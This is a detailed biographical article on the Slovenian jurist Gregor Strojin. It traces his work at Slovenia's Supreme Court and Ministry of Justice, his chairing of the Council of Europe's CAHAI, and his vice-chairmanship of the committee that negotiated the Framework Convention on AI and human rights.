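# Gregor Strojin: Slovenian jurist and chair of the Council of Europe's first committee on AI

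## From the Supreme Court of Slovenia to the Ministry of Justice, 2002–2019

Before 2019, the Slovenian lawyer Gregor Strojin worked mainly at the Supreme Court of Slovenia, and then as State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), the Council of Europe's first committee on AI. The committee examined whether AI needed its own treaty and did preparatory work for the Framework Convention, the 2024 treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Strojin now advises on AI regulation at Deloitte Legal.

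### The Council of Europe and its instruments

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states (47 until it expelled Russia in 2022), based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU member state belongs to both. Its governing body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the member governments. This body sets up expert committees such as CAHAI and adopts treaties, the best known of which is the European Convention on Human Rights.

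A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Much of what the Council of Europe produces is soft law, meaning guidelines, charters and recommendations. Governments can agree on these faster, and a court or ministry can ignore them without breaking the law. The first AI text Strojin was connected with was soft law, and CAHAI later considered whether Europe needed something stronger.

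### Education and posts at the Supreme Court

According to the OECD's short biography, *Gregor Strojin*, he holds an LL.M. (a postgraduate law degree) in International and Comparative Law and has a specialisation in information technology and intellectual property law. Neither the OECD nor his present employer says where or when he earned the degree. He had it by May 2013, when a judicial bulletin printed "LL.M." after his name.

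The OECD dates his work at the Supreme Court from 2002. In a webinar announcement, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, described him more loosely as "primarily working with" the court since that year (CAIDP, 2021). The looser wording may be more accurate, since he also took on work elsewhere. In 2009, for example, he wrote an outreach strategy for the Constitutional Court of Serbia, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe published. Neither biography specifies his first job at the Supreme Court.

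Strojin's work is better documented from 2004. By then Slovenia had passed a Media Act (2001) and an Access to Public Information Act (2003), which together gave courts much the same duties towards journalists and the public as ministries had. Between 2004 and 2006 the presidents of all Slovenian courts authorised one official, Strojin, to handle requests under both acts. He mentions this in a footnote to an article in the 2013 bulletin, which the Slovenian Ministry of Justice (2013) published with its judicial training centre. In 2006 the Supreme Court divided the job between two people, and the other courts took over the requests addressed to them.

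The Supreme Court set up a public relations service only at the end of 2009. The bulletin lists Strojin as the service's head but doesn't say when he took over. The office was small for a judiciary of about 4,800 employees. Two people looked after the courts' websites and two dealt with communication, though maternity leave left only one person in communication in 2012. In 2011 the service answered 610 sets of questions from the media and received 1,340 questions from the public through the website.

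### The 2013 article on courts and the media

The bulletin grew out of training for new court presidents and heads of prosecution offices, so Strojin's article is part argument and part manual. It does not discuss AI. The argument starts from figures showing that public trust in Slovenian courts fell as the courts became faster. Trust reached 45.3 per cent in 2000, around the time when backlogs were at their worst and the average case took some 13 months. By September 2012 the average was 3.7 months, but a poll that June had put trust at 13 per cent. In Italy, a case that went through all three levels of court took 2,625 days in 2008, against 781 in Slovenia, yet Italians trusted their courts more (38 per cent against 22, in Gallup's data). Strojin concluded that efficiency and quality of work are not the main influences on trust.

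He looked for the explanation in how people learn about courts. Media items on the judiciary rose from 3,664 in 2003 to 23,142 in 2010, but journalists covered only about a thousand cases a year out of more than a million. From Jerrianne Hayslett, an American specialist in courts and the media, he took the idea that courts focus on procedure and on reaching the correct final decision, while the media focus on producing that day's news. Judges also have to stay silent outside the courtroom to be impartial and to appear so, whereas lawyers can talk to the cameras on the courthouse steps. After deciding a case, a court must notify the parties first, usually by registered post, so they are often the first to comment.

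Strojin argued that when judges do not speak publicly about the courts, politicians do so in their place. He counted appearances in media items about the judiciary between 2005 and 2011. Two justice ministers appeared in 4,677 and 6,725 items, and two presidents of the Supreme Court in 1,447 and 754. He also applied a model by the researcher Pamela Schulz, in which public talk moves from disagreement with a ruling to disrespect, then to a loss of credibility for the whole system, and finally to demands for political change. He believed Slovenia had already gone through this process. He thought a hasty reform in 1994 had caused a decade of backlogs, which politicians later blamed on the courts.

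Strojin was cautious about remedies. Austria fines media that violate the presumption of innocence and Britain has its Contempt of Court Act, while Slovenia had nothing comparable. He regretted the gap but expected that new penalties would look like an authoritarian attempt to silence criticism and would lower trust, at least in the short run. He put more hope in teaching the public how state institutions work and in fairer conduct by ministers and lawyers. He was also sceptical of live broadcasts from courtrooms, and asked who would choose the cases, edit the footage and answer for distortions. According to the manual part, a press release should run to between 2,000 and 4,000 characters, and no court should answer "no comment". Replies should reach journalists before the story's deadline, even though the law allows seven working days.

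Strojin was writing as the courts' spokesman and head of public relations, and some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusions. He wrote that trust fell from almost half of the population to little more than a tenth, but he took the two figures from different survey series. The World Values Survey, which he also cites, shows a smaller decline, from 43.7 per cent in 1999 to 32.8 per cent in 2005, though it stops before the worst years. His narrower point that trust rose while delays were long still holds. He openly acknowledged two facts that did not fit his case well. The number of new cases had more than doubled, which could suggest that people trusted the courts in practice, and more communication by the courts had no direct effect on trust.

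### The court's data projects

In the same years the Supreme Court was changing how it used its own data. Its slides, *Judicial Data Warehouse and Performance Dashboards*, describe a central store that combines and standardises court records, and dashboards on which court presidents can compare caseloads, staffing, backlogs and the length of proceedings. Between 2008 and 2011 pending cases fell by 20 per cent, cases more than ten years old fell by 40 per cent, and the average time to a decision fell from 7.8 to 5.8 months. The court presented these as results of the project, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the dashboards from that of other changes in the courts over those three years.

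These achievements are the court's as an institution. The slides do not mention Strojin and instead quote Alenka Jelenc Puklavec, a former head of the court's Registry Department. The OECD credits Strojin with contributing to "many acclaimed projects" at the court without naming them, so nothing links him to the data warehouse in particular.

His documented digital work was on the courts' websites. His service coordinated about 140 editors across the courts, who posted hearing lists and other notices every day for more than 270,000 visitors a month. Some notices contained personal data that the courts could lawfully publish only for a limited time. The sites removed these notices automatically, but Strojin warned in the Slovenian Ministry of Justice bulletin that this worked only if the editors had entered the details correctly. This is the only example of automation in which his own part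 is clear.

### State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice

In Slovenia a State Secretary is a political appointee who assists a minister and ranks directly below them. The government makes the appointment on the minister's proposal, as it did when the politician Milan Brglez took up the same post at the Ministry of Justice in July 2024 (Slovenian Press Agency, STA, 2024). State Secretaries change with governments and reorganisations. When Slovenia created new ministries in January 2023, the government appointed several State Secretaries in one session, according to the Government of Slovenia's *33rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2023).

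Strojin's biographies date his appointment as State Secretary to 2018 but give no day or month. He was most likely appointed in the autumn, because Marjan Šarec's government took office on 13 September and named a series of state secretaries that day, according to STA's *First appointments as Šarec cabinet holds maiden session*. Its justice minister, Andreja Katič, served from September 2018 to March 2020, according to STA's *Former Justice Minister Andreja Katič nominated to return to the post*. Strojin could have started earlier in 2018, under her predecessor, Goran Klemenčič, but he certainly served under Katič, because he was still State Secretary in November 2019.

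No public document assigns Strojin any of the ministry work described here. At a parliamentary hearing in September 2018, Katič listed restoring trust in the justice system and discussing a three-year trial period for new judges among the priorities, according to STA's *Katič aspires to restore trust in justice system*. The new minister also inherited a revision of the Criminal Procedure Act, which Slovenia should have changed in 2015 to comply with an EU directive on victims of crime. The Slovenia Times' *Justice Minister Katič* reports that the minister planned to drop the most contentious provisions and keep the urgent ones. The same article reports Katič's view that the judiciary could win back trust by opening up. Strojin had argued five years earlier that Slovenian courts were already among the most open in Europe and that this had not helped them. It is unknown whether the two discussed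 this.

The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) for CAHAI's first meeting, on 18–20 November 2019, names State Secretary Gregor Strojin as Slovenia's representative, accompanied by Andrej Omerzel, a senior adviser in the minister's office.

No source gives the date he left the ministry. Political appointees normally leave with their minister, so he probably left in March 2020. By June 2021, CAIDP was introducing him as CAHAI's chair and citing his work with the Supreme Court, so he may have returned to the court.

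### The CEPEJ Charter and the move to AI

The earliest AI work mentioned in any of his biographies is also from 2018. That December, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. CEPEJ is a Council of Europe body that studies how well courts function, and is separate from the European Commission in Brussels. The Council of Europe announced the charter as the first European text to set out ethical principles for AI in the courts. CEPEJ held that AI can make courts more efficient and improve their work, provided its use respects fundamental rights, including those in the European Convention on Human Rights.

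Digital Watch's *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems* lists the five principles: respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and "under user control". They would apply, for example, if a court bought software that compared an injury claim with thousands of past judgments and suggested damages.

- Under the first principle, the claimant must still get a fair hearing before an independent judge, whatever the software suggests.
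- Non-discrimination becomes an issue if past judges awarded women less for the same injury, because the software would learn to do the same. The court would have to look for such a pattern and correct it.
- Quality and security concern the material and the machine. The judgments should come from a certified source, and nobody should be able to tamper with them or with the program.
- For the sake of transparency, outsiders must be able to examine how the software arrives at a sum. A supplier who keeps the whole method secret would make that impossible.
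- User control means that the judge can look at the judgments behind the suggestion and award a different sum, and that the claimant knows the court is using the software.

The Charter does not bind courts. The Italian judge Oberto (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, classes it as soft law, and a claimant could not sue merely because a court had disregarded it. Its five principles also proved too general to apply directly. In 2022 the CEPEJ working group on the quality of justice decided to develop a practical aid because, according to CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*, court managers and IT managers needed more concrete guidance on applying them. Świerczyński (2024), in *Operationalizing the European Ethical Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems*, presented the finished tool to judicial decision-makers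 in July 2024.

Strojin's part in the Charter is known only from his own biography. Deloitte's *Gregor Strojin* lists the Charter among the texts he "worked on", which could mean anything from drafting to sending comments, and leaves open whether he did so for the court or the ministry. The Council of Europe's *Cyberjustice and AI* attributes the text to the working group as a whole, and no known CEPEJ document confirms his role. When CAHAI first met in Strasbourg in November 2019, CEPEJ sent Merethe Eckhardt, a member of that working group. Strojin represented the Slovenian government, and the committee elected him chair.

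## Chairing CAHAI, 2019–2021

Strojin became chair of CAHAI two months after it was set up. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers had instructed it to examine, after broad consultation, whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The framework was to cover the development, design and application of AI and build on the Council of Europe's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI also had to consider existing treaties, the work of other international organisations, gender equality and the rights of people with disabilities. Its mandate ran until 31 December 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Ad hoc Committee on artificial intelligence* (2020).

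The idea of a binding treaty did not start with Strojin. On 15 November 2019, three days before the committee first met, the Council of Europe's *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) listed a move towards a "binding legal framework" among the possible questions for the study.

### Election and powers of the chair

Two senior Council of Europe officials, Jan Kleijssen and Claudia Luciani, ran the first plenary in Strasbourg until the afternoon of 18 November, when the committee elected Strojin chair. It chose Peggy Valcke, a Belgian professor at KU Leuven who works on technology and media law, as vice-chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), both had a term of one year, renewable once. The committee also elected five people to its Bureau, or steering group, for the whole mandate: Siiri Aulik (Estonia), Marco Bellezza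 (Italy), Marine Kettani (France), Thomas Schneider (Switzerland) and Wolfgang Teves (Germany).

As chair, Strojin had limited formal power. He presided over the plenary and could propose ways to settle or postpone a dispute. The plenary, in which all 47 member states could sit, elected the officers, approved the working methods and adopted the texts. It also admitted observers, which required unanimity. When it could not agree on whether to admit a group working against cybercrime, it passed the decision to the Committee of Ministers. The Bureau prepared the work between plenaries. In 2019 the plenary told it to survey existing law and the risks of AI, and a year later asked it to coordinate the working groups. The secretariat, staffed by the Council of Europe, collected contributions from governments, wrote the meeting reports and helped to present drafts. The Committee of Ministers had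 the authority to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

In December 2020 the plenary re-elected Strojin and Valcke by acclamation until the end of the mandate, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020). He had left government by then. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) lists him as adviser to the president of the Supreme Court of Slovenia, so he had returned to the court within about nine months of the change of government. The Slovenian delegation also included an undersecretary from the Ministry of Justice and the AI researcher Marko Grobelnik. The report records Slovenia's comments separately from the chair's and does not name the speaker, so Strojin cannot be credited with Slovenia's proposals, such as an observatory to track the effects of a future treaty.

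### Surveys and working groups in 2020

CAHAI had planned its second plenary for March 2020, but the pandemic began and the committee met on 6–8 July instead. At that meeting it considered the first results of its surveys, which outside experts had carried out.

Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin reviewed international law in four areas: data protection, health, democracy and justice. He found many relevant treaties, but they did not always provide adequate safeguards against the problems AI raises. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 116 soft-law documents on ethical AI. Most shared a few general principles but differed on what to do in practice. Transparency was the most common, for example, but it was unclear whether a developer should publish the source code, open the training data to auditors or do something else. In a third report, Catelijne Muller described the effects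 of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

CAHAI also asked governments about their own rules. By the end of September 2020, thirty member states had an AI strategy or policy, but only four had passed laws on specific AI systems, according to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020). The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case about AI, and CAHAI knew of none pending.

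At the July plenary the committee approved the terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group, one of its three working groups, which prepared a public consultation. The Policy Development Group, which Teves co-chaired, worked on the feasibility study, and the Legal Frameworks Group was to draft possible elements of a treaty in 2021. The Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), dated 11 November, bears the policy group's name, which suggests that this group did most of the drafting while Strojin oversaw the process.

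### The feasibility study

The study's central claim is that existing law applies to AI but leaves gaps. CAHAI described several kinds.

- Many existing rights are too general. The right to a fair trial, for instance, does not state that a defendant may examine and challenge evidence produced by an AI system. One judge might read that into the right and another might not.
- Some important principles have no explicit basis in law, among them human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, covers only personal data. Its protection against fully automated decisions can also disappear if an official glances at the result before approving it.
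- Courts mainly deal with harm to individuals. A voter can sue over a breach of their own rights, but has few ways to challenge a system that damages an election as a whole.
- Protection varies between countries, which also leaves companies unsure what rules they must follow when they sell across borders.

CAHAI argued that ethics guidelines could not fill these gaps because they depend on the goodwill of the people who apply them. It saw a particular risk where a developer's commercial interests conflict with the interests of the people affected.

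The committee then compared legal forms. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be the strongest political commitment, but it would suit broad rights better than detailed duties and would add to the work of an overburdened court. Amending Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would use existing supervisory networks, but both treaties were too narrow, and states had revised Convention 108+ as recently as 2018.

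That left a new treaty, either a convention or a framework convention. A convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. People usually cannot rely on a framework convention in court until their own country has passed a law to implement it. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* notes a further weakness of both forms: a government may vote for a treaty, or even sign it, and never ratify it.

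CAHAI also considered the objection that a treaty was premature, and that strict rules might deter governments from signing or hold back research that could save lives. It replied that the treaty need not be very detailed, since states could agree on general principles first and add protocols later, when they knew more.

### Objections at the December 2020 plenary

More than 200 members, participants and observers discussed the draft online on 15–17 December, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). Istanbul Bilgi University's *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2020), an attendee's notes, records that Strojin presented the first three chapters, which covered the background, the scope, and the opportunities and risks of AI.

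The main dispute was over the study's conclusion. The Netherlands, Sweden, Israel and Canada wanted the study to set out alternatives without recommending one. The Dutch delegation argued that hard law was not necessarily the best answer and that a bottom-up approach would show which rules were needed and at what level. It also warned that detailed rules could become outdated and create needless paperwork. Germany replied that effective rules require legal certainty, which called for a new instrument. Belgium thought the committee should give the ministers clear guidance and acknowledge that soft law was not enough. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, made a similar point, noting how much effort had already gone into soft law. Regulation also had some support from industry. Microsoft's Casper Klynge spoke in favour of a legal framework at the opening.

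Russia's position changed during the meeting, or was at least more complicated than its first intervention suggested. It first asked for a neutral conclusion, but by the end it supported a binding instrument, alongside Belgium, Germany, Hungary and Poland.

Estonia asked for a balance between a clear message and the sceptics' concerns. Strojin agreed that too many options could leave the committee with nothing to deliver. In the Council of Europe's record of the debate, this is the closest he came to taking a side. The delegations settled on asking the ministers to let CAHAI work out the elements of a framework that "could include a binding legal instrument", along with non-binding ones. The word "could" made the text acceptable to the sceptics, and the committee adopted the study unanimously.

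The same states also questioned the evidence. The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel found the analysis of legal gaps unclear and not thorough enough, and Canada asked for closer analysis of how existing law dealt with each risk. Switzerland answered that the chapter showed the gaps reasonably well, given the study's length limits. That was a fair defence of a hurried policy paper, but it did not prove that every gap required a treaty.

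Members also disagreed about whether and how to define AI. Japan asked how states could regulate something they struggled to define. Switzerland thought "automated decision-making procedures" might be easier to define than AI, while Spain preferred to leave the definition open. Strojin suggested keeping the study's broad wording and returning to the question in the Legal Frameworks Group. The study cites as a precedent the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which does not define its subject either.

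The Netherlands and Sweden also complained that the draft mixed existing rights with new ones. The Dutch wanted any new right to be necessary, useful and proportionate, and the adopted study contains almost the same words. Russia asked the committee to put the whole chapter on rights and obligations in square brackets, which usually mark text not yet agreed. Strojin reminded delegates that the Legal Frameworks Group would develop the chapter.

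Some delegations worried about overlap with EU law because the European Commission was about to propose its own AI rules, which later became the EU AI Act. The Netherlands wanted disinformation left to the EU and warned of contradictory rules. The Commission's representative acknowledged that the two bodies were working on the same issues, and CAHAI promised continued coordination. CAHAI had two arguments for going ahead despite the risk that a company in an EU country would face two sets of rules. The Council of Europe had members far beyond the EU's borders, as the German state secretary Christian Kastrop pointed out. And according to the study, the Commission's 2020 white paper dealt with fundamental rights but did not explicitly address the effects of AI on democracy and the rule of law.

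Strojin's recorded interventions were mostly procedural. He and the chair of the policy group told delegates that the study was a policy document, not a draft treaty, which made it easier to accept. He moved unresolved questions to the next stage and promised that the secretariat would pass the main national positions to the Legal Frameworks Group. He probably helped the committee reach agreement, but the minutes do not show him changing the substance of the study.

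### Consultation and the Bled presentation, 2021

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who had joined CAHAI's Bureau in 2020, led the writing of an introduction to the study for readers outside the committee. The introduction, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), also explains how AI systems work. The plenary held an extra meeting on the public consultation on 26 February 2021, and Strojin had asked the policy group to contribute to it. The consultation followed in the spring.

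On 28 June Strojin presented the committee's case at the Bled eConference, an annual conference in Slovenia. In his slides, Strojin (2021), *AI Regulation*, he argued under the heading "No legal vacuum, but …" that there were substantive and procedural gaps, that protection was uneven, that uncertainty affected the development and use of AI, and that soft law had "major limitations". He proposed a binding treaty with general principles for all sectors, combined with binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. In his view, the treaty should not be too prescriptive, so that it would last and leave room for useful innovation.

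He used human dignity as an example of how a principle could become a legal duty. The European Convention on Human Rights does not name a right to dignity, but the Strasbourg court has recognised one as implicit in it. According to the study, states may restrict some rights to protect other interests, but they must always respect dignity. CAHAI concluded that AI must not reduce people to objects that a system categorises, scores, predicts or manipulates.

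Suppose a benefits office answers its telephone with an AI system that sounds human. Respect for callers' dignity means not misleading them, so they have a right to know that they are talking to a machine. The duty to make the office tell them falls on the state, because Council of Europe treaties are normally addressed to governments, which must in turn regulate companies and public bodies through national law.

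The caller would also have a right to refuse the system if using it could harm their dignity, but the matching obligation on the slide covers this right less fully. It requires reserving a task for humans if a machine would risk violating dignity by performing it. That helps a caller whose government has already reserved the task for humans, but it does not oblige the office to provide a human for anyone else who refuses.

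Almost all of this came from the committee's study. Strojin copied the rights and duties in the dignity example and the two slides on an appropriate legal framework nearly word for word. The older treaties he cited as precedents, on medicines, biomedicine, cybercrime and data protection, also appear together in the study's first footnote.

His own contribution was the selection and emphasis. He subtitled the talk "Emerging binding legal instruments", and his phrase "major limitations" is stronger than the study's wording that ethics guidelines "can be limited in their effectiveness". He included the paragraph in which CAHAI expected a combination of binding and non-binding instruments, but left out the final paragraph, which contains the compromise word "could", and the objection that a treaty was premature. The ministers had not yet decided to negotiate a treaty, but an audience in Bled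 would have come away thinking the matter was more settled than that.

### Public profile and the final document

The chairmanship led Strojin to speak publicly about AI regulation. SEEDIG, a forum on internet governance in south-eastern Europe, listed him on the agenda of an event on whether and how to regulate AI, along with guest speakers from UNESCO and the OECD. On 2 June 2021 he answered questions in a webinar run by CAIDP.

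Politico profiled him and Valcke together as "Visionary No. 4". The profile's opening lines, which the Dutch site 1848 carries under the title *Gregor Strojin and Peggy Valcke*, describe Western anxiety about what authoritarian states could do with AI and a joint response by policymakers. This description fits CAHAI awkwardly, since Russia was a full member and had argued for a convention. But the joint profile does reflect how the committee worked, with a government appointee and an academic elected and re-elected together.

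CAHAI completed its work in December 2021 with *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, which recommended a binding treaty covering AI across sectors, supplemented by non-binding instruments. The committee's mandate expired at the end of that month, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), handled the negotiations.

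## Treaty negotiator and legal adviser since 2022

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which took over from CAHAI, first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. It elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and vice-director of Switzerland's communications office, as chair and Gregor Strojin as vice-chair. Each had a one-year term, renewable once, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). Strojin, who had chaired CAHAI, then presented its results.

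Much of CAHAI's leadership stayed on. Schneider, Siiri Aulik and Marco Bellezza had sat on its Bureau, and Peggy Valcke, Strojin's former vice-chair, became an ordinary Bureau member. Strojin also headed the Slovenian delegation and was still a senior adviser at the Supreme Court.

### Vice-chair of the CAI, 2022–2024

The committee asked Schneider, not Strojin, to prepare the first draft of the treaty. The secretariat drew up an outline of the text and a plan for the negotiations, and the Bureau endorsed both on 24 May 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022). Strojin's share of this work as vice-chair is less clear. One recorded task was representing the CAI at a round table on AI, freedom of expression and disinformation on 26 May 2023. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, organised the event, and Strojin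 reported back to the committee.

In April 2023 the members re-elected Schneider and Strojin for a second year, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023). At the same meeting they doubted that they could finish the text by September, the date the Committee of Ministers had requested. They finished about six months late, on 14 March 2024.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how far Strojin influenced the text. The drafting group met in confidence, and the published papers from the ten plenaries do not show what individual states wanted, as the legal scholar Stoyanova explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a September 2024 note, published in the Council of Europe's *Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2024), Gianluca Esposito, the Council's director general for human rights and the rule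 of law, thanked the chair, the vice-chair and the Bureau for managing "complex negotiations". This was a courtesy to all the officers together, so it is little evidence of what any one of them did.

Strojin's second term should have ended in April 2024, and the rules did not allow a third, but the next plenary was not until 17–19 September. According to the Council of Europe's meeting report, an official announced there that the mandates of the chair, the vice-chair and seven Bureau members were up. The committee elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. Strojin therefore probably remained vice-chair until September, although the report does not explain what happened to the one-year terms in between. By then he was no longer in the Slovenian delegation, for which the Council of Europe's list of participants names only Irena Vogrinčič Puc of the Ministry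 of Justice.

### From CAHAI's proposals to the treaty

The CAI inherited CAHAI's list of possible elements for a treaty. CAHAI had been divided in 2020 over whether to recommend a binding instrument. The CAI soon agreed unanimously in Rome to recommend one, open to interested states outside the Council of Europe. The Netherlands and Sweden, which had been among the sceptics, both had delegates at the meeting. The ministers welcomed the recommendation in Turin on 20 May 2022.

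Besides the 46 member states and the European Union, the negotiations also drew in eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight observers from civil society, universities and industry also took part. Louise Riondel, the CAI's co-secretary, gave this account for a June 2024 conference in Ljubljana, whose proceedings were published as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (edited by Sancin, Kovič Dine and colleagues, 2024).

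The treatment of private companies changed most visibly. CAHAI had recommended a treaty that would cover AI across sectors. The CAI's first published text, the Zero Draft of June 2022, applied equally to public and private bodies that design, develop or use AI. It also gave several rights to the "AI subject", the person whom a system affects. The Consolidated Working Draft, which the CAI published in July 2023, removed both the equal coverage of private bodies and the "AI subject" rights, and the final text did not restore them.

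If a town hired a firm to score benefit claims with an AI system, and a bank used similar software to score loan applicants, the Zero Draft would have applied the same rules to the town, its contractor and the bank. Claimants and loan applicants would have had the right to see the relevant records, to ask for human review and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Strojin had included the last of these rights in his 2021 presentation at Bled.

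The final treaty treats the two cases differently. Under Article 3(1)(a), a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, so the town and its contractor are both covered. The bank comes under Article 3(1)(b), which requires the state to "address risks and impacts" from other private actors. The state can do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to banks or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report, these measures may be administrative or even voluntary, and a state does not necessarily have to pass a new law.

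Both versions would bind banks only through national measures. The Zero Draft prescribed the same rules for banks as for public authorities, while the final text lets each government decide what to require of banks.

Stoyanova concludes that this change lowered the level of protection. But she also defends the clause on the grounds that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to companies in much the same indirect way, through states' duty to protect people from harm by others, sometimes before any harm occurs. On this reading, a government that did nothing about the bank's software could still be in breach of the treaty, though it is uncertain how much the government would have to do.

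Other critics objected to the treaty as a whole. Shortly before the final agreement, the EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity" and was concerned that pressure from foreign business interests would weaken human rights standards, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*. At the last negotiating session, the European network of national human rights institutions criticised the content of the draft and the way the committee had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had hosted Strojin's webinar in 2021, joined its statement, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, joined part of it, according to the Council of Europe's report. Equinet (2024) published its own critical observations the next day but also offered its members' help in putting the treaty into practice.

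Some commentators blame the United States in particular for the weaker safeguards. Stoyanova reports this view but warns that any single state's influence is hard to document, because the governments' positions are secret. The published drafts show what the negotiators removed and roughly when, but not who asked for the removals.

The treaty also had supporters outside government. In *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital welcomed the draft as a milestone, with a more global reach than the EU AI Act and a clearer focus on human rights. Riondel argued that it gave Europe and other regions common legal ground for cooperation. As an official of the committee she was defending her own work, but the wide participation lends her argument some support. The looser clause on companies probably made the treaty easier for more governments to accept, an advantage CAHAI had listed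 for a framework convention.

For people in the EU, the clause matters less than critics might suggest, because the AI Act applies directly to private companies that provide or use AI systems. It matters more in countries such as the United Kingdom, where protection against a private bank's software would depend on existing law and on what the government chose to do under the treaty.

CAHAI's feasibility study had suggested spelling out how existing rights apply to AI, but in Stoyanova's view the treaty does not do so. Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and according to the explanatory report, it is not meant to create new ones. She sees more promise in the treaty's principles, such as dignity, transparency and accountability, which courts could use to interpret existing rights.

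The other change concerned HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In May 2022 the secretariat planned to attach it to the treaty as an appendix. The committee later decided to make it a separate document with no legal force. Article 16 still requires states to assess and manage the risks of AI, but they can use another method. A team from the Alan Turing Institute, including David Leslie, tested HUDERIA with officials from seven countries in June and July 2024, and the Council of Europe presented it publicly that December.

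### Signatures and ratifications

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The signatories that day were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members, including Slovenia.

Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. When Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025, the Council of Europe counted 15 signatories. Stoyanova's December 2025 article counted 17: eleven Council of Europe members, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel. None had ratified the treaty, and it had not entered into force.

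At the end of 2025, Article 3 did not yet oblige any government to do anything about private companies. Commentators warned in 2020 that governments might sign the treaty and never ratify it, but too little time has passed to prove them right.

### The Ljubljana abstract

Strojin gave his view of the two European laws on AI, the treaty and the EU AI Act, in an abstract for the Ljubljana conference, which the university's Faculty of Law held on 13–14 June 2024. He wrote that both were "nearing adoption" as of March 2024.

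Strojin argues that both laws were at first based mainly on AI's effects on human rights and drew on earlier human rights instruments for other technologies. The drafters wanted rules that applied across sectors, matched the level of risk and did not depend on a particular technology, so that they would last. He says that technology, commercialisation, constitutional and political organisation, and "various strategic interests" also influenced both texts during the negotiations. He proposes to examine how these factors affected the final texts and how effective the laws might be.

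In the abstract, Strojin does not name a government, a company or a clause, or say what the strategic interests were or whether they made the laws worse. The changes to the rules on private companies could be an example, but he does not mention them. Abstracts are short, and he may have said more in the talk. His position may also have limited what he could say, since the CAI negotiated in confidence and had strongly criticised leaks.

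His claim about the common origin of the two laws is more convincing for the treaty than for the AI Act. Stoyanova contrasts them on this point and treats the Act as a product safety regime. Ulf Haeussler of the German defence ministry, who was on the same panel as Strojin, described the Act in the conference proceedings as a law to create a market for AI, with protection for consumers and their data. The Act still covers human rights, since whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on the danger to fundamental rights, alongside health and safety.

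The risk-based approach is a better example of what Strojin described, because the treaty and the AI Act both kept it but apply it differently. The treaty's Zero Draft set out several levels of risk, with bans for systems at the highest level. The CAI removed the levels early on, and the final treaty requires measures to reflect the severity and likelihood of harm. The AI Act keeps separate risk categories, with different duties for each.

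Stoyanova disputes that this makes the Act stricter. Software that helps officials examine asylum claims is in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, but it can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for the official's assessment. The limits of such tasks are often unclear. The treaty's general obligations cover the software in either case, but they are much vaguer, so a person challenging an asylum decision may find them harder to use than a specific duty in the Act.

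Strojin does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI in his professional biographies or the abstract, but another panellist, Federica Fedorczyk, criticised the AI Act for neglecting existential risks.

### Deloitte Legal and work on other AI rules

Strojin is now a local partner at the Slovenian branch of Deloitte Legal Reff, a law firm in the Deloitte network, and leads Deloitte Legal's Central European "Center of Excellence" on AI regulation. Deloitte does not say when he joined. The Council of Europe still listed him as a Supreme Court adviser at the plenary of 11–14 March 2024, but his biography in the June conference proceedings gives the Deloitte post. He probably moved that spring, unless the March list was out of date.

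The proceedings also list him as vice-chair of the CAI. If he kept that office until September, he worked for Deloitte, which sells advice on AI regulation, while serving as an officer of the committee. The CAI had approved the treaty in March, before the earliest dated mention of his Deloitte post, so the overlap would have come after the negotiations.

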